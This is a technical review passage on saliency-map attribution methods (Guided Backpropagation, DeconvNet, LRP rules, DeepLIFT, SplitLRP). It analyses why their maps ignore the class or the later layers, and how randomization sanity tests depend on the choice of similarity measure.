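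In their proof, Nie and colleagues give both averages as $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,c$, or about $0.798\,c$. These averages leave out the half of the filters that don't respond and the half of the weights that aren't positive, which contribute zero. Including them halves both averages, which makes the map four times weaker but doesn't change its direction. The picture stays the same because people rescale these maps before displaying them.

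### From patches to the picture

The argument establishes that, for random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation adds to the map a copy of every patch, scaled to the same length. Adding up these copies gives

$$\text{map} \;\propto\; \sum_j D_j^\top \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|},$$

where $D_j^\top$ puts the patch back in its place in the image. If all the patches have the same length, the sum is proportional to the image $x$ itself, apart from the borders, where fewer patches overlap. This is how Nie and colleagues arrive at their theorem, $\text{map} \approx x$.

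The patches of a real photograph vary in length, but under the formula a dim patch $(3, 4)$ and a bright patch $(30, 40)$ contribute the same thing. The result is a version of $x$ with local differences in brightness evened out, in which the objects are still recognizable.

The class doesn't appear in the formula. Each class has different output weights, but the positive parts of those weights have the same average, so the maps for different classes differ only by noise. This result also rules out an older explanation, that a network is roughly linear and the map shows its learned weights. Nie and colleagues point out that if this were true, a map of random weights should look like random noise.

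They extend the theorem to deeper random networks by arguing that the signal arriving at the first layer is again roughly normal with mean zero, because it is a sum over many units of the layer above with random weights. This argument overlooks a skew in the signal. The integral above applies to the upper layers too, so the signal going back into a layer is skewed, on average, towards the units that responded most strongly in the forward pass. This skew can safely be ignored only if the layer is much wider than the one above it. But the skew comes from the image and the random weights and doesn't depend on the class, so it makes the maps no more specific to a class than the theorem says.

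### Small filters and max-pooling

The theorem needs enough filters for the noise to average out, and how many are enough depends on the size of the patch. A patch of $p$ pixels scaled to length 1 has entries of about $1/\sqrt{p}$, while the noise in each entry doesn't shrink as the patch grows. From the averages above, the ratio of signal to noise at a typical pixel is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{N}{p}}.$$

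Small filters therefore make the image easy to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit takes the whole image as its patch. Nie and colleagues compared the two designs on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a tabby cat. Guided Backpropagation produced a recognizable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. This fits the estimate, which puts the noise at about 19 times the strength of the signal when $p = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$. They then shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and widened the hidden layer to 70,000 units, and the result was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The convolutional network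 also benefits from overlap, since each pixel lies in about a dozen patches and some of the noise cancels between them.

The fully connected network in this experiment applies the same backward rule but doesn't redraw the image, so the redrawing depends on the architecture as well as on zeroing the negative signals. A rule that failed the randomization tests on one kind of network may therefore behave differently on another.

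Like Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet discards negative signals, but it doesn't account for whether a filter responded on the forward pass. The second factor is then the average of all the filters, which is zero, so the patch drops out. As expected, DeconvNet produced noise in the random three-layer network. But after Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each small region of a feature map, the cat became visible.

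Max-pooling largely makes up for DeconvNet's missing check on whether a unit responded. In the backward pass, it sends the signal only to the unit that had the largest output in each pooling region. Units that didn't respond have an output of zero, so the selected unit is nearly always one that did, and DeconvNet ends up summing almost the same filters as Guided Backpropagation. The filters differ where no unit in a region responded, or where several did and max-pooling selected only one. Nie and colleagues suggest that these differences cause the odd texture in DeconvNet maps.

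*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that Guided Backpropagation began as an adaptation of DeconvNet for a network built entirely from convolutional layers, without max-pooling. It also gave sharper pictures in networks with max-pooling. By the theorem, the pictures were sharper because they copied the input more cleanly, so their sharpness was not evidence of a better explanation.

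### What changes in a trained network

Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues give a less formal argument in two steps.

The first step explains why a trained network returns only part of the image. Random filters point in all directions, so at least some respond to any given patch. Trained filters cover only a small part of the possible directions. In the first layer, most detect edges, so a smooth patch of sky may get no response and disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues call the set of patches that no filter responds to a "dead zone". Higher layers remove more patches, and the map shows those that still have an active path to the output.

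The second step is meant to explain why the map still ignores the class. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected, or dense, ones. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from the first dense layer and plotted histograms of their weights. The histograms were nearly the same, and the team inferred that the signals sent back from any two units of this layer would produce nearly the same picture. If $F(x)$ is that picture and $s_m^k \geq 0$ is the signal at unit $m$ for class $k$, the map is

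$$\sum_m s_m^k\, F(x) = \Big(\sum_m s_m^k\Big) F(x),$$

so the class affects only the overall strength, which rescaling removes.

This inference is weak because a histogram doesn't show which features the weights connect to, and we need to know that to conclude that two units send back the same picture. For example, the weight lists $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ have the same histogram but assign their weights to different features. Two units are also a small sample of a layer with thousands. So the claim about trained networks depends on the experiments.

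The most informative of these experiments used a partly trained VGG-16. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the Guided Backpropagation map lost more of the background. Loading weights beyond the first layer of the last convolutional block hardly changed the map, even when they included the dense layers. This agrees with the later finding by Sixt and colleagues that randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 does not change the map.

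They also randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest trained:

| Random layer in VGG-16 | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| First layer of the third block | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth block | Clean, without the background |

So the early layers matter most, as expected from a sum of first-layer filters. Nie and colleagues judged these maps by eye on a handful of images, but the differences they describe are easy to see.

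These results also count against the strongest claim in the paper, that Guided Backpropagation is in principle "unrelated to the decision-making of neural networks". Which patches survive depends on weights that the network learned for classifying images, and those weights affect every decision a trained network makes. The map could show a user which parts of the picture the convolutional layers respond to, but not whether those parts counted for or against a class, because the output weights that determine this have almost no effect on the map.

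### Different classes and an altered panda

To measure class sensitivity directly, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, picked two classes at random for each, and calculated the distance between the maps for those classes (the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences). The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for Guided Backpropagation.

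The scale of this test makes it the best evidence in the paper that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class. It is weaker evidence for the gradient. In the random network, the gradient's maps for two classes differ because each is a different sample of noise, so a large distance between them doesn't show whether a person could learn anything from either.

The team also tried an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to fool a classifier. They made it with the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The altered picture still looks like a panda, but VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot from the original picture to the altered one, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

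The demonstration is striking because someone looking at the map for "busby" would see a neat drawing of a panda and might take it as the network's evidence for a hat. But it adds less as a test than it seems to, because the original and altered pandas are nearly the same image and the 10,000 photographs had already shown that changing the class hardly affects the map. The alteration also changes which units respond inside the network, which is new, but apparently it didn't change enough of the early ones to matter. The demonstration also uses only one image, and gradient maps are noisy enough that some of the change in them may have little to do with the new class.

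Nie and colleagues got broadly similar results on ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip over layers, except for grid-like textures that they think may come from the skip connections.

### Edges in a correct gradient

If a trained network's first layer passes on mainly edges, a method that redraws what gets through will produce maps that look like an edge detector's output. Nie and colleagues made this comparison with one of the simplest edge detectors, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. At first glance, the Guided Backpropagation maps of a trained VGG-16 looked very similar to the detector's output. However, the detector marked every change in brightness along a row, while Guided Backpropagation left out parts of the background.

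Adebayo and colleagues set everything in an image except its edges to zero and computed new saliency maps for what remained. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full image. They take this to show that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image. But a good method could give the same result if the classifier relied on edges, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

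It is tempting to conclude that a map of edges is a bad map. A calculation by Adebayo and colleagues shows why that would be a mistake. They consider a network with a single filter of 3 by 3 weights $w_{kl}$, a ReLU at every position, and an output that just adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if not. Away from the border, the true gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}.$$

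The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an evenly coloured region, the units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient has the same value throughout. At an edge, only some units are active, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map.

A single row of eight pixels is enough to see this. Let their brightness be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and let each unit take the brightness of its right-hand neighbour minus twice that of its left-hand neighbour. In the even stretches, this gives −1 or −5, so those units are inactive. Only the two units on either side of the edge respond, each with $5 - 2 = 3$, and the score is 6. The gradient is

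$$(0, 0, -2, -2, 1, 1, 0, 0).$$

This map marks only the edge, and its values are exact. Brightening the fifth pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, brightening the third by the same amount lowers it by 0.2, and small changes to the first or last pixel have no effect. The edge appears in the map because of how this filter responds to the image. With a different filter that adds up each pixel and its two neighbours, every unit responds, the gradient is 3 at every pixel away from the ends, and the edge disappears from the map.

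In this network, Guided Backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient. The output adds up the units with a weight of 1 each, so every signal on the way back is positive and the extra rule removes nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar may make edges visible in deeper convolutional networks.

The two methods give different results only when some output weights are negative, as they are in any real classifier. Suppose a second class gives every unit in the row a weight of −1. The gradient becomes $(0, 0, 2, 2, -1, -1, 0, 0)$, which still marks the edge and correctly reverses every sign. Guided Backpropagation discards all the signals and returns zeros everywhere. With many filters and a mixture of positive and negative weights, enough positive signals survive to fill in the map for either class, and the two maps look much the same. A user therefore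 can't tell from the edges alone whether a map is a faithful gradient or a redrawn image, but can find out by comparing it with the map for another class.

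## Why some relevance-propagation rules lose the later layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the z+ rule also gives nearly the same map for different classes. The rule passes back only positive shares of relevance, and averaging them layer after layer removes almost all of the difference between classes. Guided Backpropagation has a different cause, since it discards negative signals on the way back. Sixt and colleagues derived the z+ result mathematically and found the same insensitivity in most of the modified backpropagation methods they tested. By then, researchers had used the rule for tasks such as locating evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

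### Products of non-negative matrices

Under the z+ rule, lower unit $j$ receives this share of the relevance of upper unit $k$:

$$Z_{jk} = \frac{\max(a_j w_{jk},\, 0)}{\sum_i \max(a_i w_{ik},\, 0)}.$$

The shares form a matrix with one column for each upper unit. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. To get the map, LRP starts with a list $R_L$ that holds only the score of the chosen class and multiplies it by one such matrix per layer:

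$$R_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R_L.$$

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. Two explanations start as differently as possible, one with all its relevance on the first unit and the other with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Start at (1, 0) | Start at (0, 1) | Gap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
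| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.999 |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the two explanations by $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$. After fourteen layers the gap would be about 0.00000005, around the limit of single-precision arithmetic. Both explanations approach $(0.571, 0.429)$. Starting with a larger class score only makes the whole map stronger, and rescaling removes that difference.

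Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that approaches a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other. Then the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single column $c$:

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^\top.$$

Multiplying the matrix $c\gamma^\top$ by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, a multiple of $c$. The top of the network can therefore change the strength and sign of the map but not its pattern. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each later multiplication combines the columns in non-negative amounts, so the new columns span a narrower cone inside the previous one.

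Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if no row has a non-zero entry in both. In a network, this means that the two upper units send relevance to completely different lower units. If the matrix has columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, for example, relevance from the two units never mixes, so their explanations stay distinct however many times the matrix is applied.

A real network has a fixed number of layers, so it never reaches the limit, and the theorem alone doesn't show that sixteen layers are enough. That depends on the speed of convergence, which Sixt and colleagues found to be exponential in simulations. A rough calculation shows how fast it can be in wide layers. Draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, keep only their positive parts, and assume that all activations are equal. Any two columns then have a cosine similarity of about $1/\pi \approx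 0.32$. (With signed weights it would be about zero.) If the relevance lies on $N$ units and passes down through one more layer of this kind, the similarity becomes about

$$\frac{N + \pi - 1}{N + \pi(\pi - 1)}.$$

The formula gives 0.999 for the hidden dense layers of VGG-16, which have 4,096 units each. Two classes with quite different shares in the top layer would then be almost indistinguishable one layer down. This is only a rough guide, because trained weights aren't independent random numbers.

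### Slower convergence in convolutional layers

Convolutional layers mix relevance less, because each unit sends relevance only to the small patch in its receptive field. If the kernels cover a single pixel, units at different positions share no lower units, so their columns are orthogonal. The pattern across channels then converges separately at each position, while the distribution of relevance over positions is preserved.

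Because 3 by 3 kernels overlap, relevance spreads outward by one position per layer. On a 7 by 7 feature map, units in opposite corners reach a common lower unit after three layers. On a 14 by 14 map, this takes seven. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect global convergence to be slower for convolutional layers than for dense ones, but they note that the overlap still causes considerable convergence in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional stack works on a 7 by 7 map.

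### Cats, dogs and random relevance

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs. They used 200 validation images.

For one photograph, VGG-16's z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were each scaled to the range from 0 to 1, and the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371. Anyone who used the map to see why the network preferred the cat would have got practically the same picture for the dog.

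Sixt and colleagues repeated the comparison on all the images, with the correct class and a randomly chosen one, and then ran the cascading weight randomization test, measuring similarity with SSIM in both experiments. With the z+ rule, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map. This fits the theorem, because LRP starts from the class score, which can turn negative when the weights are random. The researchers therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher SSIM. For the z+ rule and the other methods that converge, SSIM stayed close to 1 both when they changed the class and when they randomized the later layers.

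Two maps can have a high SSIM just because they contain the same picture, so these numbers alone wouldn't prove that the backward pass loses information. The team's own measure, cosine similarity convergence, tests this more directly. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with a list of random numbers and propagated it down as usual. They then repeated this with a second random list and calculated the cosine similarity of the two results at each lower layer. If the product of the matrices below the chosen layer has rank 1, the two results point in the same direction and the similarity is 1. With five random lists per image, they had 1,000 such paths for each network.

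This test doesn't require a second network or a judgement about how similar two pictures look. Cosine similarity takes account of signs, so it doesn't rise just because both results contain the same input as a factor. Only the chain of matrices can make two unrelated lists align. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the lists aligned for every modified backpropagation method in the study except DeepLIFT. The similarity increased layer by layer towards the input, so the measure also shows where the information is lost.

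The study also included Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad, a variant that discards all but the largest backward signals. These methods apply a cut-off to the signal, so their backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices and the theorem doesn't cover them. Sixt and colleagues say these methods fail in a different way, and cite Nie and colleagues' proof that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

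### Rules that keep negative shares

Whether an LRP rule escapes the theorem depends on what it does with negative contributions. Suppose an upper unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 4, 2 and −1 from three lower units. The LRP rules divide the relevance as follows:

| Rule | Share for 4 | Share for 2 | Share for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (LRP-z) | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
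| α = 2, β = 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 3.33 | 1.67 | −4.00 |
| z+ (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1. The αβ rules multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtract the second from the first. The cone argument fails once there are negative shares. For example, in a two-unit network with columns $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$, each layer doubles the gap between two explanations instead of shrinking it.

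LRP-z does not lose the later layers because, in a network without biases, it reduces to gradient times input, and the gradient's matrices contain both positive and negative weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore count it as a gradient method.

LRP-z maps are hard to read. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), applying LRP-z to VGG-16 without further processing gives disappointing results because some of the sums in the denominator are close to zero. If a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 50 and −49. With an ε of 0.25, the ε-rule reduces these shares to about 14.3 and −14.0, and it absorbs most of the relevance instead of passing it on. But small denominators can't be the whole explanation. In a network without biases, a unit's relevance is proportional to the sum in the denominator, so the two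 cancel and leave the ordinary noisiness of gradients.

The theorem does not settle whether the αβ rules converge, because their matrices have negative entries but the positive ones may still dominate. In the experiments, the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1 converged, and even α = 5 and β = 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues report that large enough values of α and β prevent convergence but produce noisy maps.

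Averaging over positive shares removes noise from the maps, but it also removes the influence of the later layers. Designers of these rules therefore face a trade-off between clean maps and maps that depend on the class.

PatternAttribution has a different starting point. It assumes that a layer's input $h$ contains noise as well as signal, and estimates the direction of the signal for a unit with weights $w$ as

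$$a = \frac{\text{cov}[h]\, w}{w^\top \text{cov}[h]\, w},$$

where $\text{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The related method PatternNet sends $a$ back in place of the weights, while PatternAttribution sends back the entry-by-entry product $w \odot a$.

Multiplying vectors by a covariance matrix pulls them towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. For the perpendicular weight vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the formula gives $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, -0.1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Sixt and colleagues measured this effect in VGG-16 and found that, in almost all layers, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the next one (a matrix with a single non-zero singular value has rank 1).

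They could not prove that PatternAttribution always converges, but it did in their experiments. The two-input example suggests why. The products $w \odot a$ are $(0.9, 0.1)$ for both units, so the method makes the columns identical. More generally, if the inputs of a layer are uncorrelated, entry $j$ of the product is proportional to $w_j^2$ times the variance of input $j$, so it can't be negative. Correlated inputs can produce negative entries, which is presumably why a general proof is difficult.

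DeepLIFT passes the test because it lets positive and negative effects mix. It keeps separate slopes for positive and negative changes relative to the reference input. For a positive change in a lower unit, it combines them as

$$r^{+}_{\text{below}} = W^{+\top} r^{+}_{\text{above}} + W^{-\top} r^{-}_{\text{above}},$$

where $W^+$ holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. The second term can therefore cancel part of the first. To check that this mixing is what matters, Sixt and colleagues removed it by using only $W^+$ for the positive slopes and only $W^-$ for the negative ones. The altered DeepLIFT converged, as they had predicted. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a comparison of unrelated methods would be, because they changed only one part of a working rule.

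### Composite, contrastive and newer rules

Composite LRP uses the basic rule or the ε-rule in the dense layers near the output, where the z+ rule converges fastest, and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues report that this combination makes VGG-16's maps change under weight randomization but doesn't help enough on ResNet-50.

The architectures explain much of this difference. In VGG-16, the lowest of the three dense layers has separate weights for each position of the last feature map, so it can send different amounts of relevance to different parts of the picture. The convolutional layers below it start at 14 by 14 positions and get larger toward the input, so three layers of 3 by 3 kernels can't mix relevance across the whole map. ResNet-50 has a single dense layer, and its mostly positive rule starts on the 7 by 7 map, where three such layers are enough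 to connect all positions. Even on VGG-16, the repair is partial, because the class can change which regions are bright, but the converged matrices still determine the fine detail within each region.

Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for the remaining classes, then subtracts the second from the first. The shared pattern cancels, so the result looks more specific to the class. Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not remove the convergence. In the two-unit example, the difference between the two explanations after three layers is $(0.027, -0.027)$. Rescaling turns this into a strong map, but its pattern is always $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, whatever the starting relevance was. In a larger network, the difference can take more forms, and it does contain real information about the class. But most of that information fades with depth, leaving mainly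 the part that the matrices shrink most slowly.

The developers of LRP have since moved away from the pure z+ rule. In their 2019 overview of the method, Montavon and colleagues recommend the basic rule near the output, the ε-rule in the middle and a new γ-rule near the input. The γ-rule replaces each weight $w$ by

$$w + \gamma \max(w, 0)$$

before it calculates the shares. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the z+ rule. For the contributions of 4, 2 and −1 above, a $\gamma$ of 0.25 gives shares of 0.77, 0.38 and −0.15. This is also the value that Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use for standard LRP. The γ-rule remains in use elsewhere too: *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) adopts it for a general description of LRP as a chain of propagation matrices. The framework normalizes these matrices on the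 condition that their entries have a positive sum, which still allows individual entries to be negative.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the γ-rule at moderate values of $\gamma$. The rule may still not be sensitive enough, since the αβ rules converge despite their negative entries. Finding out would require measuring the convergence for each network and each choice of $\gamma$.

Transformers need additional rules because their attention layers multiply attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. One approach treats the attention weights as constants when propagating relevance backward. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

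Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1 for each position. If a rule treats them as constants, repeated attention layers average over positions much as the matrices in the theorem do. But the value weights between these layers have both signs. The basic rule and the ε-rule keep those signs, which gives some protection against losing the later layers. A positive-only rule for the linear layers would remove this protection. Even negative shares don't guarantee that a map depends on the later layers, since the maps of the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 changed very little on the vision transformer in *Playing the Network Backward*.

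### One explanation for both failures?

Nie and colleagues explained the behavior of Guided Backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues did the same for the z+ rule. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a single explanation for both in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, and use it to argue that the maps are informative after all.

The alignment of a map $R$ with the input $x$ is the cosine similarity of the two. A "negative filtering rule" is a backward rule that sets some terms of the gradient calculation to zero so that the result at each layer has a larger inner product with that layer's activations. Guided Backpropagation does this by dropping negative signals, and the z+ rule does it by dropping negative weights. RectGrad is also a negative filtering rule.

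Zheng and colleagues give two theorems. The first extends a result by Nie and colleagues, on Guided Backpropagation in random networks with one hidden layer, to any negative filtering rule. It also no longer requires normally distributed weights, only weights that have mean zero and favour no direction. The second theorem covers several layers. If the weight vectors of the hidden units have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a backward signal proportional to the activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a signal of independent random numbers does. Alignment in one layer therefore helps alignment in the next, which the team calls a cascade.

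Measurements on VGG-16 support the cascade explanation. Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient rule with a negative filtering rule layer by layer, starting from the top, and the map aligned better with the image as they replaced more layers. Alignment was stronger with random weights than with trained weights. They expected this because trained weight vectors are further from being at right angles to each other and vary more in length.

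For the z+ rule, though, the first theorem needs a correction. Zheng and colleagues describe this rule as a filter on the individual weights, so the relevant average over random filters is that of $\max(w_j, 0)$, counted only when the filter responds to the patch $y$. For normally distributed weights with standard deviation $c$, it equals

$$\frac{c}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(1 + \frac{y_j}{\|y\|}\Big).$$

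For the patch $(3, 4)$, the z+ rule gives a result proportional to $(1.6, 1.8)$, whereas Guided Backpropagation gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. The z+ result is a uniform grey plus a faint copy of the patch, and the copy gets fainter as the patch gets larger. Rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 removes the grey, which may be why the two methods' pictures look alike. The methods are similar, but they don't both return the input in the sense of the theorem. When the z+ rule then multiplies by the input, that factor adds a much clearer image.

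Zheng and colleagues also try to show that their theory predicts more than the older ones. Instead of randomizing the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16, they removed some of them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in dense layers and only the first row and column of each kernel in convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues, reading the rank-1 theorem as predicting no change whatever happens to the top layers. But the theorem describes a limit, and Sixt and colleagues say that convolutions converge only locally at first. Removing almost all the top connections leaves relevance at only a few positions, which can still affect the map if the network has not fully converged.

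Another of their experiments fits the convergence account well. They sent back relevance only from the largest 10% of the activations in a layer, and then only from the smallest 10% above zero. The two maps differed when the relevance started from a low layer, but the difference shrank to zero when it started from higher layers. They meant this to show that large activations don't explain the insensitivity, but it also shows that different starting signals lead to the same map, for the z+ rule as well as for Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad.

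The most important claim in the paper is that these maps show the input information that the network uses in its decision, even though they aren't importance scores. To test it, Zheng and colleagues scaled a Guided Backpropagation map to the range of pixel values and fed it to the network as if it were an image. They then compared the last layer's features $A^*$ for the map with the features $A$ for the original image, each multiplied by the output weights $v_k$ of the class:

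$$S = 1 - \frac{\|v_k \odot A^{*} - v_k \odot A\|_1}{\|v_k \odot A\|_1}.$$

The experiment used a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 92.47%. The text gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but a figure caption gives it as ImageNet. The scores formed two groups, one above zero and one below, and the network classified the original images correctly more often in the group above zero.

A high score on this measure doesn't show that a map contains information about a decision. A procedure that ignores the network and returns a copy of the input gets the highest possible score. Its map, scaled to the range of the pixels, is the original image, so $A^* = A$ and $S = 1$. A method that partly redraws the image will score well for the same reason. The link with accuracy may only mean that the network is more reliable on pictures it can still recognize from their edges.

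The team's experiments with backdoors have a similar weakness. A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker plants in the training data so that the network outputs a chosen class whenever the trigger is present. Zheng and colleagues tested four kinds on 5,000 clean and 5,000 altered images. The maps alone were enough to reproduce the network's decision for BadNet and Dynamic, but not for InputAware and WaNet. The team reports that the maps correctly highlight the triggers. That would be useful for finding a backdoor, but early layers that respond to the trigger could produce the same highlights whichever class the user asks about. Comparing the map for the attacker's class with one for the altered image's original class would show whether the highlight depends on the class.

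Zheng and colleagues use the alignment theory to explain why randomizing the upper layers hardly changes a map, although it drastically changes the decision. If their explanation is right, the map can show which parts of the image were available to the upper layers, but not which parts those layers used.

### SplitLRP in 2026

A more recent method repeats the problem in a new form. Zimmermann and Loho split a trained ReLU network $f$ into two networks without negative weights, $g$ and $h$, so that $f = g - h$. They do this by carrying a positive and a negative stream through every layer. If $W^+$ now holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the sizes of the negative ones, then

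$$z^{+} = W^{+}a^{+} + W^{-}a^{-}, \qquad z^{-} = W^{-}a^{+} + W^{+}a^{-}.$$

The original layer would compute the difference $z^+ - z^-$. SplitLRP then applies the ε-rule to the split network. It slightly outperformed LRP with the γ-rule at localization on VGG-16.

As a check, Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after, averaging over their test images:

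| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |

SplitLRP ranks the pixels in practically the same order whether or not the last three layers contain learned parameters, as measured by rank correlation. Yet it looks more sensitive to those parameters than DeepLIFT when similarity is measured by SSIM.

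A change in the map's overall strength could produce this contradiction. If one map is $k$ times the other, the pixels keep the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but SSIM is about $\big(2k/(1+k^2)\big)^2$, which is 0.50 for $k = 2.4$. The total relevance in SplitLRP always equals the positive stream's output for the class, and randomizing the last layers changes that output. So if Zimmermann and Loho compared the maps without scaling them first, their SSIM scores may reflect little more than a difference in strength.

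They attribute the insensitivity to the non-negative weights, which make the gradients of the split network so large that changes in the last layers have little effect. Without countermeasures, activations in the late layers reached the order of $10^{18}$. Sixt and colleagues' theorem explains the insensitivity more directly. The ε-rule normally keeps negative shares, but a network with no negative weights or activations produces none, so the rule does the same as z+ and the chain of matrices converges.

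The equations also show how the information about the class is lost. Let $p$ and $q$ be the gradient signals going back through the two streams. A linear layer passes their sum $p + q$ through the absolute values of the weights, and their difference $p - q$ through the signed weights. The sum never cancels, so it grows much faster than the difference and dominates each stream. The difference behaves like the ordinary gradient, but it becomes too small to affect the order of the pixels.

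Zimmermann and Loho did not include LRP with the γ-rule in this randomization test, although it is one of their main baselines elsewhere. Their results are therefore evidence against the split version, but they do not show how sensitive the recommended rule is.

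## How task, sign and similarity measure change the test results

Rank correlation showed almost no change in SplitLRP's maps after randomization, while SSIM showed a fairly large one. Such conflicts are common in these tests because the results depend on choices that have little to do with the attribution method. A method that is sensitive to the parameters can fail if the experimenter drops the signs of the scores or picks a task where trained and random networks should produce similar maps, and a poor method can pass because of noise.

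### Signs and black pixels

The argument over signs began with a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which preceded "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". It reported that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both by eye and on similarity measures. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the lower layers dominate the maps, and that the architecture strongly shapes what those layers represent even without training.

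Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended Integrated Gradients, which they had developed with Qiqi Yan. They randomized a small MNIST network from the top down and compared its Integrated Gradients maps for 50 digits in three ways:

| What they compared | Rank correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Stays near 1 |
| Absolute scores, only pixels that aren't black | Drops to about 0.4 |
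| Signed scores, all pixels | Drops to 0 |

The high values in the first row come from the black background, which covers nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and scores zero in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly demonstrated the effect with pairs of random positive lists, which had a rank correlation above 0.8 when half of their entries were zero in the same places. (The formula given earlier for shared black pixels predicts 0.86.)

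The 0.4 in the second row arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel value. The strokes of a digit have grey edges, so bright pixels tend to get larger absolute scores than grey ones whatever the network has learned. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digits by random numbers, the products had an average correlation of 0.424, about the same as the correlation between the maps of the trained and randomized networks.

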